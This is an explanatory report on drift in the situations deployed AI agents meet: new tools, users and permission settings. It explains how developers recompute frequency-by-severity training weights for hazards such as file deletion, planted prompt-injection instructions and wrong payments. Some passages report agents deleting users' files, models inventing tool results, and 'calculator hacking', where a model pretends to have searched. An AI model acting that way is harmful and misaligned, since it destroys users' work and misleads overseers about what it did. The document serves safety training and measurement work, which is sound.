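# Drift in the situations AI agents meet after launch, and re-estimating their safety training weights

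## How training weights depend on what agents meet in use

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks through tools, such as reading and sending email, editing files, running programs or making payments. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each attempt is called an episode, and the trained model's way of choosing actions is called its policy.

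Only a small fraction of an agent's sessions contain a situation in which a wrong action would do serious harm. A training set drawn at random from ordinary use would include very few of these situations, so developers add more on purpose, and they need a rule for how much each kind should count. A common-sense rule bases this training weight on how often the situation occurs in use and how bad a mistake would be. But after launch, agents get new tools, users and jobs, which change how often each situation occurs, and the old weights no longer fit. Any such change over time in the situations a deployed agent meets is called drift.

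### Why developers oversample danger

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose an office agent handles 1,000,000 sessions a week. Of these, 400 involve a possible irreversible deletion of files (hazard A), 40 involve text, such as an email or web page, with planted instructions meant to hijack the agent (hazard B), and 4 involve a possible payment to the wrong party (hazard C). A developer who drew 100,000 training episodes at random from this traffic would get about 40 cases of A, 4 of B and, most likely, none of C.

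Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, analysed the same problem for self-driving cars. Training follows a gradient, which is an estimate, made from a limited batch of data, of which changes to the model would improve its score. If only rare events carry information about safety, the noise from ordinary data obscures that information. Liu and Feng proved that the variance of a gradient estimated from all the data is at least 1/ρ times the variance of one estimated from the critical events alone, where ρ is the share of critical events. For the office agent, with 444 hazard situations in a million sessions, the factor is about 2,250; for C alone it is 250,000. The proof makes two idealised assumptions, that ordinary data contribute nothing to the gradient on average and that the size of a gradient does not depend on whether the event was critical. The second assumption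 holds best early in training.

Developers deliberately put hazards into training. OpenAI had observed that its coding agents were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits in the middle of a task. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes adding a simulated user who made conflicting edits during reinforcement learning, and rewarding the model for leaving those edits in place. This setup is close to hazard A. *ToolHazard* (2026) covers something like hazard B, with 60 training environments that contain planted instructions and a reward equal to the score for the real task minus the score for the injected task.

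The training mix should also include harmless tasks. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) used about 2,000 tasks, some harmful, some benign and some that an agent can do either safely or unsafely, so that a policy could not succeed by reacting to surface cues.

### Hazard situations and incidents

A hazard situation is one in which a wrong action by the agent would do serious harm, whether or not the agent errs. An incident is a hazard situation in which the agent takes that harmful action. Other fields make similar distinctions. OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* uses "AI incidents" only for actual harms and "AI hazards" for potential dangers. The medical-device standard ISO 14971 distinguishes hazards, hazardous situations and harms. *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices* illustrates the standard with a cancer screening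 test that misses a case. The miss is a hazardous situation, and harm depends on how the disease develops. The probability of harm is then the probability of the hazard multiplied by the probability of harm given the hazard.

A handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files show the difference between incidents and hazard situations. According to a statement by OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, reproduced in Willison (2026), this happened most often when the user had given the agent full access with no sandbox, a restricted area in which errors do little damage. The agent tried to set up a temporary home directory by redefining the variable that points to the user's home directory, then deleted the real one by mistake. Each deletion was an incident. The hazard situations were all the sessions in which an agent with full access tried the same thing, including those in which no files were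 lost and nobody reported anything.

Published misbehaviour rates are usually incident rates, which depend on both how often situations that invite misbehaviour arise and how often the model misbehaves in them. A change in either can change the rate. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns would violate the company's harassment policy. To make such forecasts, OpenAI takes recent conversations, replaces the old model's reply with one from the candidate model and counts the bad replies. OpenAI lists drift in production traffic among the reasons its forecasts can be wrong.

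Training weights should be based on how often agents meet a hazardous situation. Suppose a developer weighted by incidents instead, and the agent learned to handle deletions well. Deletion incidents would nearly vanish from the logs, their weight would fall towards zero, and deletion episodes would drop out of training. The agent can then start making the old mistakes again. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) reported this kind of relapse in experiments on toy problems, where a standard learning algorithm stopped avoiding catastrophes once the catastrophic examples had left its memory of past experience, and then repeated them. Those agents were far simpler than today's, but developers can easily avoid this loop by counting every time an agent meets the situation, including the times it responds correctly.

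The successes are also informative. Liu and Feng (2022), in a preprint also titled *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argued that crash data alone is not enough to train a car, because an accurate gradient requires near-misses as well as crashes.

### The weighting formula

For each kind of hazard k, let fₖ be its frequency per million sessions, sₖ the severity of one incident, and pₖ the probability that the policy takes the harmful action when it meets the hazard. The expected harm per million sessions is

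H = Σₖ fₖ × sₖ × pₖ

Without the severity term, this is the sum driving researchers use for accident rates. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* multiplies the probability of each driving situation by the probability of an accident in it, then adds up the results for all situations.

Training mainly changes pₖ, which is multiplied by the fixed product fₖ × sₖ. Each training weight is one of these products divided by their total. In the office example, the severity is 1 for a wrongful deletion, 5 for obeying a planted instruction, and 50 for a payment to the wrong party. After launch, the developer adds a payments connector, which lets the agent pay invoices, and C rises from 4 cases a week to 40.

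| Hazard (illustrative figures) | Severity | Cases a week at launch | Frequency × severity | Weight | Cases a week with connector | Frequency × severity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: file deletion | 1 | 400 | 400 | 50% | 400 | 400 | 15% |
| B: planted instructions | 5 | 40 | 200 | 25% | 40 | 200 | 8% |
| C: wrong payment | 50 | 4 | 200 | 25% | 40 | 2,000 | 77% |

At launch, cutting the failure probability of A by one percentage point prevented 4 units of harm a week, and the same cut for C prevented 2. With the connector, the same cut for C prevents 20. The weights for deletions and planted instructions shrink even though these situations have become no rarer, because each weight is a share of a total that has more than tripled. A developer who kept the launch weights would give C a quarter of the emphasis, although it now accounts for three quarters of the harm at stake.

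The percentages divide up only the hazard part of training; ordinary tasks make up the rest. Nor do the weights have to equal the sampling shares, the fractions of episodes that the developer draws from each kind. If qₖ is the sampling share, each episode of kind k can count with an importance weight of

fₖ × sₖ ÷ qₖ

On average, training then minimises Σₖ qₖ × (fₖ × sₖ ÷ qₖ) × pₖ. The shares cancel and H remains.

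With launch shares of 50%, 25% and 25%, every episode has an importance weight of 800. After the connector arrives, the developer can keep the same shares and raise the importance weight of C to 8,000, or change the shares to about 15%, 8% and 77%, which makes all three importance weights 2,600. Both choices have the same objective, but the first gives a noisier gradient because it uses fewer payment episodes and counts each one ten times as much as the other episodes.

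The correction goes back to work on simulators. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, studied settings such as computer networks in which links occasionally fail. They simulated failures much more often than they really occur, and multiplied each resulting update by the failure's true probability divided by its simulated one. Their algorithm starts by simulating rare events half the time, then moves that rate towards the events' share of the total value at stake, without letting it reach zero. Their learner only evaluated a fixed policy. *FIRE* (2022), on moving services between computers at the edge of a network, applied the same correction while the policy was still changing.

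Frank and colleagues assume that the true probability of the rare event is known, but for a deployed agent it is estimated from logs, and drift makes the estimate wrong. They also assume that rare events occur independently of what the learner does. This fits hazard B, since attackers plant text regardless of the agent's habits, but it fits hazard A less well. An agent that seldom uses the delete command meets fewer deletion decisions, so retraining can itself change how often hazard A occurs.

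A task's effective weight in training can also differ from the weight it was assigned. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method for language models, compares the scores of several attempts at the same prompt. When all the attempts score the same, the prompt contributes nothing to the update. In *Multi-Task GRPO*, Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) found that the share of such prompts varies widely between tasks, so a task with many of them can stay undertrained even after its weight is raised. They corrected this with a sampler that keeps the prompts that do contribute in the intended proportions. Their tasks were reasoning puzzles and mathematics, but a hazard that the agent nearly always handles correctly would also produce many prompts that contribute nothing. Experiments would still be needed to show whether the weights then shift a large model's behaviour as far as the arithmetic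 suggests.

### Other weighting rules

Frequency × severity is one rule among several, and they differ in how much drift hurts them.

A worst-case rule trains on whichever kind of situation the policy currently handles worst. It ignores how often each kind occurs, so a change in frequency cannot make it out of date, but a rare and mild hazard may take up most of the training. The rule is also unstable if applied strictly. When Ramesh and colleagues did this, nearly all the weight went to one task, then jumped to another when that one became the worst. A softened version raised accuracy on the worst task by 16 to 28 percentage points over standard GRPO. In *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training*, Zang, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that the worst data source changed an average of 20 times per 1,000 training steps in reinforcement learning, and 41 times when the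 model learned from example answers.

Another family of rules counts only the worst outcomes. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024) defines conditional value-at-risk as the average over the tail, the set of worst scenarios that together have a chosen small probability. Suppose the office agent fails in 1% of hazard situations of every kind, and the rule counts only the worst one in a million sessions. At launch, deletions would make up about 12% of the harm counted, compared with 50% under the plain formula, because more harmful incidents fill the tail first. The tail average is hard to estimate because few observations fall in the tail, as Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) point out in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*. They fitted a statistical model of extreme values to the tail, and in a financial hedging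 test the resulting policies lost less under extreme scenarios than policies trained on the raw tail average.

Developers can also limit expected harm. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a rule that maximises helpfulness while keeping expected harm below a threshold. A multiplier sets how much harm counts against helpfulness, and it grows whenever harm exceeds the threshold. The split between deletions and payments still depends on how often each appears in the training prompts, so any error in those frequencies also affects the limit.

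### Kinds of drift

Researchers on data streams call these changes concept drift. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) distinguishes a change in how often each class occurs from a change in what the members of a class look like. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022), an overview, gives "label shift" as one name for the first kind. For agents, the two kinds of change cause different faults in the formula.

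A known hazard can become more or less common, as C does when the connector is added. fₖ is then out of date, and recounting the hazard and recalculating the weights corrects this. If a hazard's severity changes, for example because the payment limit rises, sₖ needs a similar update before the weights are recalculated.

The same hazard can change form. Attackers might move their planted instructions from the body of an email to calendar invitations. If the frequency stays at 40 a week, the formula gives the same weight as before, even though the training episodes no longer resemble what the agent meets and pₖ may rise. The developer then needs new episodes, because changing the weight on the old ones would do little.

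A hazard can also appear that had no weight at all. If the office agent gains the ability to share folders outside the company, it can leak documents, and the sum has no term for that. Importance weights cannot fix this, because they would divide by the hazard's sampling share, which is zero. Someone has to notice the new hazard, name it and build episodes for it.

Each of these changes can happen at different speeds. In a step change, also called sudden or abrupt change, a new pattern replaces the old one at a single moment. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) cites the jump in consumer behaviour caused by COVID-19 as an example. For the office agent, a step change occurs when a connector goes live for every customer on the same day. In gradual change, the old and new patterns coexist for a time, as when customers adopt the connector one by one. Many writers distinguish this from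 incremental change, in which a single pattern shifts smoothly with no clear before and after. Attack wording that evolves week by week would be an example.

Recurring change brings an earlier pattern back, and *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) gives the seasons as its example. If an office's customers pay most invoices at the end of the month, C might occur 25 times in each of three quiet weeks and 85 times in the fourth, which still averages 40 a week. A developer would set the weight of C at 68% after counting only a quiet week, 88% after counting only the last week, and 77% after averaging over the whole month.

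## What changes after launch: tools, users and uses

In the office example, one new connector made hazard C, a possible payment to the wrong party, ten times as frequent. Several studies from 2026 measure how fast the tools, users and tasks of real agents change. They track things that affect hazard frequency, such as tool downloads and permission settings, or the rate at which a model misbehaves. Developers can use these studies to judge how quickly a weight may go out of date, but none of them counts hazard situations directly, so developers need their own logs to measure the frequencies.

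### New tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets agents find and call outside tools. Developers publish these tools in small programs called MCP servers, which might let an agent read a calendar, edit files or send a payment. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public servers created between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model labelled each tool as perception (reads data), reasoning (analyses data) or action (changes something outside the agent). Fourteen people checked 100 tools each and agreed with the model's label 81% of the time.

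Stein estimated use from downloads at two large software libraries. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months, and from 21% to 71% among servers published by registered companies. Tools that control a whole browser or computer accounted for most of the rise. The shift matters for hazards A and C because an agent that can only read cannot delete a file or pay an invoice. If the chance of a hazard per action had stayed the same, hazards per tool use would have risen to about 2.4 times their earlier rate.

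That multiple is a rough guide to the size of the change, and less reliable than the direction, because a download shows that someone installed a server, not that an agent called its tools. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download figures, and counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server. A browser server with 20 action tools therefore counts 20 times as much per installation as a server with one payment tool. Servers that run on someone else's machine need no download, so they aren't counted. Stein warns that the data may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. On Smithery, a registry that records use, IT tools made up about 80% of uses, compared with 90% of downloads.

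The number of servers that can make payments grew about 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The number of public tools of all kinds grew about 36-fold over the same period, so payment servers roughly kept pace with the rest, and their growth is weak evidence of a surge in hazard C. A training weight depends on how often a hazard occurs per million sessions, which a count of servers doesn't measure. A developer needs to know how many of its own users connect a payment tool and how often they use it.

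The supply of tools kept growing through the summer of 2026. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, counted 16,548 servers in the official MCP registry on 14 July and 24,135 on 22 August, a rise of 46% in 39 days. Many published servers do not work; of 400 locally installed servers drawn at random, only 195 completed the opening exchange with a test program. Servers available only remotely grew from 43% of the registry to 50%, so a method based on downloads now misses about half of it. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reports 1,328,233 tool specifications from 17 marketplaces, far more than Stein's total. These were extracted from source code, so the difference does not measure growth.

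Existing tools change as well. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced 515 servers through 9,273 versions and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1% by the latest version. In its weekly tests of remote servers, the share that responded properly fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in 12 weeks. But change is uneven across servers. Afsar cites a study by Bharti of 19,099 servers over 89 days, in which only 8.6% rewrote their descriptions and the most active 5% produced 61% of all changes. An agent that relies on a few servers that change often can see far more change than average.

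A tool update can affect any term in the weighting formula. Suppose a file tool used to move deleted files to a recycling bin, and a new version erases them immediately. The agent deletes files as often as before, but more of those deletions are now hazard situations. An update can also raise pₖ, the probability that the agent errs. To test this, Liu and colleagues had a language model modify 123 servers in ways that imitated real updates. On the modified servers, GPT-5.4 performed 13.7% worse and Claude Sonnet 4.6 performed 14.4% worse. The experiment used ordinary tasks, so it does not show whether the agents also became more dangerous.

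### Users and their permissions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses whole sessions from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and single tool calls from customers who build their own agents on its models. The data are from late 2025 and early 2026. In Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

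Approval affects whether a situation is hazardous. A mistaken delete command would do no harm if the user caught it before it ran, but it would if the user had turned approval off. Experienced users still supervised the agent, interrupting it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.) Anthropic attributes this to experienced users moving from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when something went wrong. Part of the difference may also arise because people who dislike unattended agents give up the product early.

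The longest turns also changed. The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It rose smoothly across model releases, so better models were probably not the only cause. It declined somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic suggests this was because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and because people returning from holiday may have replaced hobby projects with narrower work tasks. Meanwhile, the median turn stayed at around 45 seconds. A developer who tracked only typical sessions would have missed the change, although many hazards may occur in unusually long and ambitious sessions.

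Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls from its customers' agents and classed 0.8% of the actions as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Most irreversible actions are not hazard situations, because a mistake in them would do little harm, but the figure shows how longer sessions raise the frequency per session even if no single action is riskier than before. At this rate, an agent that makes 10 calls per session takes 80,000 irreversible actions per million sessions, and one that makes 20 takes 160,000.

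The 0.8% comes from one snapshot, so it can't show whether the share is changing. Claude did the labelling, and privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from reading the underlying records. The researchers could not tell real actions from tests, and suspected that many of the riskiest-looking calls were security evaluations. Agents that make many small calls also count for more in the sample.

User habits change gradually, but a developer can change permissions for many people in one day. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, except for people who had chosen their own default. In this mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) also reports that in June,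 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule to let some commands run without asking, and that this share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks.

Anthropic had also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study, in which it replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. On these figures, users who stop reviewing add only a little to the harm from wrong commands, because about 86% already get past human review. Auto mode, the new default, removes almost nine tenths of that harm. Real users may catch more than the testers did, since the testers were not working on their own projects. Anthropic also published the results in support of a product change.

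Auto mode also lets the agent work for longer without stopping, which gives it more chances to encounter a hazard. The new default may therefore lead to more risky decisions per session but less harm from each wrong one. In the weighting formula, a developer can account for the classifier's blocking by lowering the severity or by excluding from fₖ the situations where the classifier would step in, but doing both would count the same protection twice.

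### Bigger tasks and new kinds of work

Codex is OpenAI's agent for coding and, increasingly, office work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that its weekly active users grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026, with the fastest growth among people who are not developers. At least four in five of the users at the start of June had therefore not been active at the start of January, so a developer who set weights in January would have based them on a small minority of the June users.

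Tasks also got longer. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual users sent at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more, and by May 2026, 25.6% did. A language model estimated these times for requests from a 0.1% sample of individual accounts that allow OpenAI to train on their data.

This measure can rise because each person sends more requests, even if the requests are no bigger. If 1% of all requests are worth eight hours or more, someone who sends 2 requests has about a 2% chance of sending one that big, and someone who sends 30 has a 26% chance. The study's figures for smaller tasks suggest that more requests per person explain only part of the rise. The share of users who sent at least one request worth an hour or more went from 35.4% to 70.2%. If users are alike and their requests are independent, 2.8 times as many requests per person would explain that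 increase, but explaining the eight-hour figures would take about 14 times as many. So the share of requests worth eight hours or more probably rose as well, perhaps fivefold.

New kinds of users can arrive quickly. At OpenAI, Codex produced almost none of the AI output of legal, recruiting and similar teams in January 2026 and about 20% in early April. The share then rose to roughly 75% within a month, during a company campaign with training sessions. OpenAI's staff are unusually keen users and have no usage limits, so most companies will move more slowly. But if one of the office agent's large customers ran a similar campaign in its finance department, hazard C could become much more common within weeks.

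Figures from later in 2026 show no slowdown. OpenRouter passes requests on to many companies' models. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter finds AI agents drive most token use on its platform* (2026) reports that accounts associated with agents used 79% of the tokens (word fragments that models read and write) on the service in November 2026, up from 19% in December 2025. Agents use many tokens per task, so their share of tasks is probably smaller. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports polling by Epoch AI and Ipsos in which the share of US adults who used AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March to 19% in August. More than half of the August group must have been new to near-daily use. The poll covers AI of every kind, so it is better evidence about how many inexperienced people may soon try agents than about agents themselves.

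### Changes in traffic while the model stays the same

Downloads and user counts do not measure how far misbehaviour rates move as a result. The closest published measurement comes from OpenAI's work on deployment simulation, the method behind its system-card forecasts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes the full procedure. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations and has a candidate model rewrite one reply in each. An automated audit searches the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. Graders with fixed instructions then count 20 known kinds, 11 of disallowed content and 9 of misaligned behaviour, such as inventing the result of a tool call. After release, the same graders count the same kinds in real traffic to check the forecast.

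The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, held between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers left out Codex, customers who build on the models directly, Enterprise accounts, and conversations with attached files, so the main results describe chat better than they describe agents. For GPT-5.4, the team filed its forecasts before release. It revised them later, after improving the simulation but before looking at the real rates.

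OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be about 15 or 7. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 84% of cases. For disallowed content, it was right in 12 of 13 such cases, while OpenAI's older test, a set of prompts that had previously caused trouble, was right in 7.

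Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat a much simpler forecast, which assumes that every rate stays where it was under the previous model, but the two did about equally well overall. The simulation came closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It also came closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. An old estimate is hard to improve on when the rate has changed little, so most of the gain from new data comes in the categories whose rates have changed.

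The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The simulation had predicted a steep fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate tripled. The method did better at discovering this behaviour. By simulating the earlier release of GPT-5.1, where calculator hacking first appeared, the team found that the audit would have caught it before launch.

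To find where such errors came from, the researchers compared three rates for GPT-5.4: its rate in real use, its rate when it answered again in its own users' conversations, and its rate when it answered in conversations from GPT-5.2's time. The first two rates involve the same traffic, so a gap between them comes from the simulation, for example from tools that respond differently than in real use. The last two involve the same model and simulation, so a gap between them comes from the traffic. The largest errors, including calculator hacking, came mainly from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

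The factor of about 2.5 is useful for setting training weights because the model stays fixed and only the situations change. The GPT-5.2 conversations date from 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026 and the GPT-5.4 ones from 12 to 26 March, about ten weeks apart on average. Over that time, the change in traffic altered the rate of one kind of misbehaviour by that factor, and the rates of the others by less. Users may not have caused all of the change, because each conversation also contains earlier replies by the model then in service, and GPT-5.2 may have led people into different situations from GPT-5.4.

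The researchers also looked at weekly misbehaviour rates while a single model was in service. The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change between successive deployments. For a typical category, the week in which OpenAI measured therefore mattered more than which of two successive models it measured. Among the categories that varied most, above the 75th percentile, a new model made the larger difference.

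This is some evidence of drift in use, because a model's weights do not change during a deployment. But OpenAI updated the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation, and made other adjustments while the models were running. The comparison cannot separate the effects of these updates from changes in what users did. Chance probably contributed too. GPT-5.2 gave unsafe answers about self-harm at a rate of 5 per 100,000, or about ten cases in 200,000 conversations over seven weeks. Counts this small can easily double from one week to the next by chance.

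The team had drawn its conversations from a long period to cover more situations and smooth out seasonal swings. After seeing the weekly rates, it concluded that the most recent traffic might have been a better choice, although a shorter window contains fewer rare cases. In another experiment, the team replaced OpenAI's recent conversations with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The older data was still informative, but the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. WildChat users also differ from today's ChatGPT users in ways unrelated to the data's age, so the increase is not due to age alone.

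OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. At launch, hazard C occurs in 4 of every million sessions, or 1 in 250,000, so wrong payments would be too rare to measure even if the agent made one every time. The study also does not cover a sudden change in what the agent can do. Conversations from before the payments connector contain no invoices for the agent to pay, so replaying them with a new model would not measure how often payment hazards will occur.

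Agent sessions are harder to replay, because doing so could repeat their deletions and payments. Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools in about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI staff. This model could consult the original session, the code as it was then, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of outside services. A second model then tried to tell the simulated sessions from the real ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model lacked the extra information, the figure was 11.6%. This suggests that developers can simulate agent traffic realistically, but the researchers have not yet shown that these simulations forecast misbehaviour across several agent releases.

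Weekly movement also appears in an agent that conducts live job interviews for a recruitment firm. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) compares human ratings of 2,611 recordings from March to August 2026, corrected for differences in reviewers' strictness, with the firm's record of three updates to the agent. The agent's reliability moved noticeably between updates. The causes could include unrecorded settings, changes that a supplier made to a model without renaming it, or a different mix of candidates, as the number of interviews nearly doubled between March and September. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks, the uncertainty from this movement is as large as the biggest effect they saw from any update. They call the estimate imprecise because it depends on a few sudden shifts. The movement is also in how well the agent performed, so it is closer to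 a change in pₖ than in fₖ.

### Separating a change of mix from a change of rate

A hazard's overall frequency can change when the mix of users changes, even if each group meets the hazard as often as before. Suppose that new users account for 80% of the office agent's sessions and meet hazard C at a rate of 2 per million, while experienced users account for 20% and meet it at 12 per million because they give the agent bigger jobs. The overall frequency is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 4 per million. If experienced users grow to 40% of sessions, it rises by half, to 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 12 = 6 per million.

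In general, if u is a group's share of sessions and r is the hazard's rate in that group, the overall frequency is the sum of u × r over all groups. A change in it splits exactly into two parts:

change in frequency = Σ (change in u) × (average r) + Σ (average u) × (change in r)

The averages are halfway between the old and new values. The first sum is the effect of the change in mix, and the second is the effect of the change in rates. Suppose experienced users' share grows to 40% and their rate also rises from 12 to 15. The overall frequency then goes from 4 to 7.2, an increase of 3.2. The change in mix accounts for 0.2 × (13.5 − 2) = 2.3 of this, and the higher rate accounts for 0.3 × 3 = 0.9.

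| Situation (illustrative figures) | Experienced users' share of sessions | Rate, new users | Rate, experienced users | Overall frequency per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 20% | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| More experienced users | 40% | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| More experienced users, with a higher rate | 40% | 2 | 15 | 7.2 |
| Many new users, with both rates up by a tenth | 10% | 2.2 | 13.2 | 3.3 |

In the last row, both groups meet the hazard more often than at launch, yet the overall frequency falls because the newcomers have a low rate. If the number of sessions also doubles to 2 million a week, the agent meets hazard C 6.6 times a week instead of 4. The weekly count then rises while the frequency falls, so watching only one of them would give an incomplete picture. A similar change in the mix of users may explain why the longest turns in Claude Code got shorter as the number of users doubled.

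A hazard's training weight depends on its overall frequency, whatever caused that frequency to change. With C at 6 per million and the other hazards unchanged, C's weight rises from 25% to 33%. Knowing the cause helps a developer predict later changes. Newcomers gain experience, so when growth slows, the share of experienced users will rise, and so will the frequency of hazard C. A developer can forecast this from sign-up figures before it appears in the hazard counts. A higher rate within one group needs a different explanation, such as a new tool or a changed setting.

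The cause also affects which training episodes to build. Experienced users account for 60% of the cases of C at launch, and 80% when they make up 40% of sessions. More of the episodes should then look like their sessions, with longer tasks and approval switched off.

Real usage data contain both kinds of change. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) attributes part of the fall to coding work that moved to the company's programming interface, which Claude Code uses. A hazard typical of coding would have become rarer in the chat logs even if programmers met it as often as before, so a developer should count across all its products before concluding that a hazard has declined. Anthropic also found, in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions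 from October 2025 to April 2026, that the estimated value of the typical task rose by about 25%, with increases in almost every kind of work. A shift between kinds of work cannot explain the increases within them, although a shift towards experienced users within each kind still could.

The split depends on how the groups are chosen. Users could reasonably be grouped by experience, job, permission settings or connected tools, and a change of mix in one grouping can look like a change of rate in another. For example, experienced users' rate may rise from 12 to 15 because more of them have connected a payment tool, even though those with the tool meet the hazard as often as before. Finer groups would show this, but they contain fewer cases. With a million sessions a week at launch, new users would meet hazard C an average of 1.6 times a week and experienced users 2.4 times, so a developer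 would need many weeks of logs to tell whether either rate had changed.

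## Counting hazards in logs consistently over time

A developer estimates hazard frequencies by counting hazard situations in the agent's logs each week. The weighting formula uses the level of the count, and changes in the count show drift. Changes are harder to measure than the level. A method that finds 80% of cases every week will still detect a doubling, but if it finds 80% one week and 95% the next, the count will rise even when the hazard frequency hasn't changed. The developer therefore has to keep the hazard definition, the denominator, the sampling method and the grader (the model or classifier that labels sessions) the same, or measure how each change to them affects the count.

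### Defining each hazard

A hazard situation counts whether or not the agent errs, so its definition should describe only what the agent encountered. For hazard B, the definition might be: "The agent read text, from someone other than the user or the developer, with instructions for an AI system to do something the user did not ask for."

The definition also needs rules for ambiguous cases, such as whether a session with five planted emails counts once or five times, and whether to count a newsletter that asks AI assistants to recommend its products or a security team's test of its own agent. In most of these cases, applying the same rule consistently matters more than which rule the developer chooses. If a rule has to change, the developer can apply the new one to stored sessions from earlier weeks and recalculate the counts.

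The grader also needs a category for each hazard. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. Its AI judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation. In 220 test conversations, the judge wrote 114 notes about faults in the shopping cart or in the step where the customer confirms the order, and it scored 113 of them under brand voice, so a count based on the scores would have shown no confirmation faults.

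### Choosing a denominator

Suppose that six months after launch, the office agent has more users, each user runs more sessions, and each session involves more tool calls.

| Illustrative figures, per week | At launch | Six months later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with hazard B | 40 | 90 | +125% |
| All sessions | 1,000,000 | 1,500,000 | +50% |
| Tool calls | 10,000,000 | 30,000,000 | +200% |
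| Active users | 200,000 | 250,000 | +25% |
| B per million sessions | 40 | 60 | +50% |
| B per million tool calls | 4 | 3 | −25% |
| B per million users | 200 | 360 | +80% |

All three rates are correct. Each tool call has become a little safer, but a session now contains twice as many, so the typical session is more dangerous.

OpenAI has published some rare-event figures per user. According to Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025), the company estimated that about 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Such a figure counts each person once, however many conversations they have, so it can rise because people use the product more. It also can't be converted to a rate per conversation without further data. If every user had 20 conversations that week, and those who showed signs did so in only one, the rate would be 35 per million conversations.

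Social media companies often care about exposure instead. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Manickavasagam, 2026) describes a system that measures the share of views that went to content breaking a policy, so a post seen a thousand times counts a thousand times.

Sessions are a natural unit for training weights because a training episode resembles a session. Any denominator gives the same split between hazards if every hazard uses it, because it cancels when each product is divided by the total. Mixing denominators distorts the split. If the developer counted B per million tool calls and the other two hazards per million sessions, B's launch weight would fall from 25% to 3%.

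The meaning of "session" can change too. If a product update keeps sessions open overnight, the agent may do the same work in half as many sessions, which would double every rate per session. Storing weekly totals of tool calls and users alongside the session count makes this change easy to spot.

### Sampling sessions

Carefully grading a million sessions a week may cost too much, but a random sample of 10,000 would contain only 0.4 cases of B on average.

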